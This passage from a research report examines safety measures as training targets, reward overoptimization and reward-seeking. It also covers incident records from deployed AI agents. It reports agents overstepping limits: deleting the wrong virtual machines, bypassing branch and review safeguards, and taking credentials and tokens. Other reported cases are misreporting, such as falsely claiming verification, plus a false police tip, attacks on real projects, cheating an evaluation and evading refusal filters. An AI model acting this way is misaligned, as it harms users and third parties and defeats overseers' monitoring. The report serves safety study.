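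Only ReGuard had all three in the form that worked for robots, because its tasks came with a map and a price list. The certificate and POLAR don't need near misses because they train nothing, but both rely on people to write down in advance what each tool can do. That is feasible for a file system with six actions or an airline's booking tools. But a general-purpose shell can run any program, including one the agent has just written, so a list of its tools is little help in predicting what the agent might do.

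Simulated near misses were the easiest requirement to meet, since every experiment that trained a model used a simulator or sandbox. The distances are harder to trust outside driving and shopping. MOSAIC's rankings come from a language model, and the judge in the driving task shows that such a signal can badly mislead training. POLAR's scores come from people who know the tools, but Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence behind each score a hypothesis, with no proof that the recovery would work.

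## Experiments on turning a safety measure into a training target

Most of the distances in the experiments on language agents came from a judge, often another language model. A policy trained on such a distance may score well because it is safe or because it has learned to reach situations the judge scores incorrectly. The main objection to margin objectives is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

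### How optimization selects for error

Let $g$ be a policy's true margin and $\hat g$ the margin that a learned judge reports, so that $\hat g = g + e$, where $e$ is the judge's error. Among all policies with a reported margin of $s$, the average true margin is

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \hat g = s] = s - \mathbb{E}[e \mid \hat g = s]$$

Training pushes the reported margin $s$ up. A policy can reach a high $s$ through a large true margin $g$ or a large error $e$, so policies with high scores tend to have larger errors than policies in general. If $g$ and $e$ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width around zero, half of any score is error on average, so a policy with a reported margin of 4 has an expected true margin of 2. Raising the score still makes the policy safer in this case, but the true margin rises by only half as much as the reported one on average.

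Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose a judge scores possible policies for the walker beside the drop:

| Policy | Share of candidates | True margin | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks along the edge | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its distance | 9.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Exploits a blind spot | 0.1% | −1 | 5 |

The judge is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000, and its average error is 0.006 cells. Now let training draw some number of candidates at random and keep the one with the highest score:

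| Candidates drawn | Average score | Average true margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 3.19 | 2.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The true margin peaks at about 2.8, when there are around 40 candidates, but the peak cannot be detected from the score. Checking the judge beforehand on 100 random candidates would probably not help either, since there is a 90% chance that none of them exploits the blind spot.

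In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate this breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a limit on how hard they optimize. The example supports the first claim, because the position of the peak depends on how common the blind spot is, which the developer doesn't know. The second claim is less secure, because a developer who can occasionally measure the true margin can watch for the peak during training and stop there. However, the true margin may be hard to measure for a real catastrophe.

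### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but the scores from the large one rose to a peak and then fell.

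Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. The large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies to generating $n$ answers and keeping the best, as in the walker example, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the errors outweigh the gains. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is standard in RLHF, did no better than stopping training early.

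These scores measured the general quality of answers, using a neural network in place of people. The cost models in Safe RLHF also learn from comparisons, so a similar curve seems likely for them, but it could peak at a quite different point.

Combining several judges can delay the decline. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and maximized the lowest of their scores. This almost eliminated the decline when they picked the best of $n$ answers, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. In the walker example, only one candidate in a million would fool two judges with independent blind spots, but adding a second judge with the same blind spot as the first would not help.

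In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The first reward was a safety measure, an existing auditing tool's score for how concerning the findings were. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. A second reward, for correctly identifying a behaviour the researchers had planted, also failed because the auditor learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

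Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Half of each training batch also tested whether the auditor would avoid flagging harmless models, and without such cases it raised too many false alarms. On held-out evaluations, the trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its score for realistic investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although training did not target that measure. This is useful evidence that the auditor learned more than how to score well with its judge, since that alone would not be expected to make its investigations more realistic.

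### Training on the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the clearest example of two models with similar test scores that deserve different amounts of trust. The test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples:

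| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first set, every example showed a model declining a temptation very similar to those in the test, and training on these examples barely helped. The researchers got the ethical reasoning in the next two sets by adding instructions about values when generating the answers, and they removed those instructions before training. In the last set, the model only gave advice to a user who faced the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight.

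Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looked for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. They report the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

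The distance between the advice and the test explains only part of the result. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model took the harmful option 19% of the time, so ordinary advice was hardly better than no training. The experiments don't show how well a model trained on the test-like dilemmas would have done on the audit if those dilemmas had been rewritten in the same way. The researchers also compared many versions of their datasets on this test. Keeping the best version is a mild form of optimization for the test, so the audit is better evidence.

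Another experiment used training material that was even less like the test. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well in situations that didn't involve blackmail, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers usually train for the task after training for safety. Kutasov and colleagues caution that these methods don't replace good rewards, and that they would not expect them to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards in an environment that encourages it.

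### Learning what the grader wants

In the walker example, training reached the judge's blind spot by chance, after drawing enough candidates. A capable language model could look for a blind spot, because it can form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

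They therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy read the same kind of material with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

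A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the developer has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. Using two copies rules out the simpler explanation that reading about a style makes a model more likely to use it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap grew over the run, but the gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended much more on what it thought earned reward at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

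The measure gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit faulty rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned the behavior less strongly.

The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the trend on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a short course project on one model, but the original trend also came from a single run.

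Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what is rewarded and leave its underlying preferences as they were. A good score on a safety evaluation is also weaker evidence that such a model is safe, because the model may be behaving well for the evaluation's grader.

### Why an unrewarded trait can spread

Nobody has to reward deference to the grader for it to become common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in such traits follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, suppose a training update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor $w$, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if not. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

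$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average factor. The trait spreads if answers that have it tend to earn more reward, whatever the reason.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader. These answers pass 60% of the time and the others 50%, and each update multiplies the probability of a passing answer by 1.2. The average factor is 1.12 for answers with this trait and 1.10 for the rest, so one update raises the trait's share only from 10% to about 10.2%. If the pass rates stay the same on new tasks, the share reaches 40% after 100 updates and 80% after 200. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the traits of language models during real training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

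Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) also quantifies the training pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In a toy model called *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

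This prediction is awkward for anyone who hopes to fix safety training by adding variety. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to their safety environments made scores on the dilemmas improve faster, even though the tools were of no use. The prediction and this result are compatible if the outcome depends on what the varied environments have in common. A model can learn good behaviour as a general strategy if all the environments reward it, but if each has a grader with different faults, the only strategy that works everywhere may be to work out what the grader rewards. An experiment that varied the number of environments and the quality of the graders separately could settle this.

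### Keeping the measure informative

Keeping a second measure out of training is the remedy with the most evidence. Kutasov and colleagues used one to find that training on test-like dilemmas had improved behaviour little outside the test, and Gao and colleagues used their large reward model in the same way. A second measure also revealed the rise in harmful answers when Entesari and Fazlyab combined their constraint with Antibody's safety training. But the measure loses its value if developers keep retraining until the model passes it, and a reward-seeking model may pass it anyway if it can tell what the test rewards.

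Hashimoto and colleagues require separate data for each stage of the calculation behind their safety guarantee. Splitting up one store of experience afterwards does not count, because data gathered in a single run may not be independent. Even independent data correct only for luck in the sample, not for a blind spot in the judge. If the same judge scored the walker's blind-spot policy on 1,000 new walks, it would give a margin of 5 every time.

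Retraining the judge deals with that kind of error if somebody notices it. If people corrected the blind spot in the walker example and the next one were ten times rarer, training could draw 1,000 candidates and reach a true margin of 2.6 instead of 0.47. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models about once a week with new human comparisons of their latest models' answers. People preferred the resulting model to one trained on the same number of older comparisons. A person can safely read and compare chat answers, but the method is much less attractive when the missing example is a wiped database.

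Training on a safety margin defined by outcomes requires no judge. Pandya and colleagues' driving task comes closest to testing this approach directly. The driver trained on distances to obstacles arrived safely far more often than the one trained on a language model's judgements. However, the language model was a poor judge from the start, so the experiment shows the value of an accurate training signal more than the effect of optimizing an inaccurate one.

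### Margins that training cannot inflate

If the error $e$ is zero for every policy, optimization has no errors to select for. This is nearly true of Yang and colleagues' simulated robot, whose margin is an exact distance. A policy can raise its minimum distance only by staying further away, however long training runs. The simulator can still be wrong. If it leaves out slippery floors, a policy that runs across them will get too large a margin. Anything learned from an exact margin can also be wrong, as when ReGuard approved unrecoverable actions.

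Errors that are always on the cautious side do no such harm. Interval bound propagation never overestimates the true margin, so $e \le 0$ for every network. The true margin is therefore at least as high as the score, however hard training has pushed the score up. Optimization also makes the measure more accurate, because one way to raise the bound is to find a network on which it is nearly exact, as happened in Gowal and colleagues' experiment. The guarantee covers only the property the designer wrote down, which in that experiment was that the label stays the same when pixels change slightly.

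Bank balances fall in between. A ledger records the balance exactly, so a shopping assistant can't inflate the figure with reassuring words. But if each training episode ends after 30 days, the assistant can keep the balance high by choosing purchases billed on day 31.

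## Records of deployed language agents

OpenAI trains its coding agent, Codex, not to destroy users' data, which is the clearest commercial case of training against a specific catastrophe. It publishes both test scores for many of its models and records of what its agents do at work, so outsiders can check to what extent better scores led to better behaviour.

### Training against data loss

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex with the simulated user described earlier, whose conflicting edits the model had to leave in place. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports how it and three earlier models scored on a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes. OpenAI ran versions of the test again for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better:

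| Model | Card of December 2025 | Card of April 2026 | Card of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 0.73 |

GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it. That doesn't show that the training failed, because the two models differ in many other ways and the cards include no score for the same model trained without the simulated user.

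It is also hard to tell how much of the later rise to 0.90 came from training. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, so their scores reflect those instructions as well as the training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wanted an agent that could work more independently, and it relied on training and left out the extra instructions. Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

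An agent can also avoid destroying anything by not doing its task. The July card therefore adds a score for completing the task correctly without overwriting the user's data, and GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. If the scores are shares of runs, these models still failed the task in about half of the runs in which they left the user's data alone.

### Neighbouring tests

The GPT-5.5 card includes a harder task. After a long session in which both the agent and a simulated user have changed the files, the agent has to undo its own changes and keep the user's:

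| Model | Original test | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the original test but worse on the new one. It had apparently learned to leave a user's edits alone but not to tell them apart from its own. Anthropic found similarly weak transfer when it trained Claude on dilemmas similar to those in its test. OpenAI then trained its agents on the new task as well. GPT-5.5 was far better at perfect reversion, but its score for preserving the user's work hardly rose.

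OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, contains no test of data destruction, and Codex stayed on the July models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, measures destructive actions in a different setting. The agent works in simulated email, sales and project-management software, where vague instructions and similar-looking items invite mistakes. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask for approval:

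| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For destructive actions, adding a page of instructions to the older model worked as well as replacing it with the newer one. For the other outcomes, the newer model without those instructions did better than the older model with them. The zeros are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. Zero failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%, which is about Sol's initial rate.

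OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

### Replaying real work

OpenAI also forecasts how a new model will behave by replaying old tasks, a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes a real task that an employee gave to Codex, keeps the conversation up to the agent's last turn, and has the new model write that turn. Another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from that time, so the new model can't damage anything real. A monitor, also a language model, then grades the turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as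 deleting cloud data without approval.

The simulation is fairly realistic. OpenAI showed a language model the original turn and GPT-5.6 Sol's turn and asked which was real. The model picked Sol's 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart.

In April, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each reached grade 3 in 0.01% of cases. But GPT-5.5 had more low-grade misbehaviour, and it more often acted as though existing work was its own. Yet it scored better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on every test of protecting the user's work, so the tests ranked the two models in the wrong order on a behaviour very close to the one they were meant to measure.

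In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of the new model. It describes the absolute rate as low. It suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause, since Sol would keep pursuing a goal beyond what the user intended and treat actions as allowed unless somebody had clearly forbidden them.

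OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3, about one in 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73, about one in 740. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol. This partly answers the objection that Astra received fewer flags because it suspected a test, though a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

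Sol's rate in September, 0.135%, is not comparable with the 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in April, because OpenAI changed its severity grades between the cards and nearly doubled the number of categories it tracks. The method also replaces only the last turn, so it usually tests a model from a position that another model reached. An agent that gets into unusual trouble early in a task could look better in the replay than in use.

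### The wrong virtual machines

One case that OpenAI's monitor found in real internal use involved data loss. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them, and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

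The possible harm, losing a user's unsaved work, is the one OpenAI had trained its agents to avoid. But in the training OpenAI describes, the agent comes across edits that it should leave alone, whereas here the user had asked for a deletion and the agent chose the wrong machines. Defining failure as "reverts the user's edits" would miss this case, while "destroys data the user still needs" would cover it. Users care about the broader definition, but nobody knows how to turn it into a program. A penalty for irreversible actions would have applied to deleting the wrong machines, but also to deleting the three that the user wanted to delete.

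The July card's other examples do not involve data loss. In one, Sol updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. In another, a remote job could not read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to the remote machine. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but had not authorized it to move credentials.

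In most of the published examples of Astra's grade 3 behaviour, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and worked around a safeguard or missing permission that was in the way. When asked to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch, Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

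### Coding sessions in the wild

All of this comes from one company's account of its own products. In 2026, outside researchers examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from their own work. They counted how often an agent oversold its success, by making its work sound more complete or better tested than it was, and how often it evaded monitoring, by weakening a check on its work without the user's permission.

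Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each transcript against detailed written criteria. The researchers had tried the criteria on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the results. A case counted as severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, for example if unreviewed code went live. For every case marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best argument that nothing wrong had happened and then decided whether the finding should stand.

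Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one session, code needed an approving review before anyone could merge it into the project's main branch. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own work and put the requirement back, and the merge triggered an automatic deployment. In another session, an automatic check blocked an agent from editing code that it was supposed to delegate to other agents, so the agent deleted whatever triggered the check.

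The 1.9% figure depends heavily on who contributed to the dataset. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no checks to evade, so the rate in closely supervised projects could be much higher. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models, because different models worked on different tasks. They did not count data loss separately, so the study doesn't measure how common that failure, which OpenAI's training targeted, is in ordinary use.

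The cases expose a weakness in the checks on coding agents. These checks are often files and settings in the project that the agent has permission to edit. The robot experiments did not have this weakness, because the policy had no access to the filter that replaced unsafe commands before they reached the motors.

### Incidents nobody had listed

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's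 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A designer would probably not have included "submits a false murder tip" in a failure set beforehand. Records of use are valuable mainly because they reveal failures like this one, which no training objective or test had named. The delay limits the protection they offer, since developers can use a two-month-old record to improve the next model but not to undo the action.

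Also in July, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

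An internal OpenAI agent broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test around that kind of task, using the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. It planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding evaluation system, which the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

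OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test, although it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that a lesson from training carried over to a new situation. A test by the UK institute was less reassuring. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some cases it wrote malicious code for other people's software and invented identities to get the code accepted.

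Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 12% overstates the danger. Still, two tests inspired by similar incidents gave 0% and 12% for the same model, so a 0% result on one test does not show that the problem is solved.

### Finding the cause

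Incident records do not show why an agent misbehaved, or whether another training objective would have prevented it. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI changed the model, the training and the cautious instructions. Any of these could have contributed to the rise in severe actions. OpenAI's best guess is that the rise came from greater persistence.

A replay can separate some of these causes because the researcher can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. The UK institute did this when it changed what the model believed about its target. Deployment simulation could provide a similar comparison for margin objectives. A developer would train two copies of a model, reward one for keeping further from data loss, and replay the same tasks with both. None of the records described here contains such a comparison. Astra's 54,218 tasks produced only 34 severe flags of all kinds, so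 a comparison limited to data loss might need millions of tasks.

### The checks that stay in place

OpenAI keeps several checks around its trained agents, including the default sandbox described earlier. In the cloud, the sandbox is an isolated container on OpenAI's computers. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces the limits. The sandbox protects everything outside the workspace, but a user's conflicting edits are inside the workspace, where the agent must be able to change files. Training aims to prevent damage there.

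A sandbox also protects only as long as people keep it closed. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no internet access. OpenAI says users then asked for a choice, partly because an agent may need to install software that they forgot to include. Users can now allow access to particular sites or the whole internet for each project. Some tasks require a network, and an agent without one could not have helped the user who wanted three remote machines deleted.

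Confirmations require a person to approve a risky action before the agent takes it. On OpenAI's standard test in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions. Yet in the adversarial workplace tasks published in September, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of cases with the confirmation policy in place. The tasks differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but a developer who looked only at the July test would have thought there was almost nothing left to fix.

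Auto-review is a runtime filter built into Codex. A second model assesses certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, blocks those it considers unsafe, and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested what agents do after such a refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the filter. Astra made no such attempts. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards for the test.

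OpenAI also strengthened its protections against unauthorized actions before releasing Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions during real use, looks for signs such as destructive changes that nobody requested, and can pause or end the work. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious from the commands alone, so the monitor may help prevent data loss if it pauses the agent before the deletion. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to spot without the reasoning, and Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI thinks there is no substitute for the model's own alignment, which it regards as the main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer.

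A monitor also works best on failures already described in its instructions. In April, OpenAI tested its internal monitor on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled grade 3, and the monitor gave them that grade or higher 97.6% of the time. To simulate unforeseen failures, OpenAI then removed the descriptions of each category of misbehaviour from the instructions, one category at a time. The monitor still gave 95% of the grade 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so at that point most unforeseen failures of that severity would not have reached them. OpenAI was developing further stages of monitoring to find unusual cases among the lower grades.
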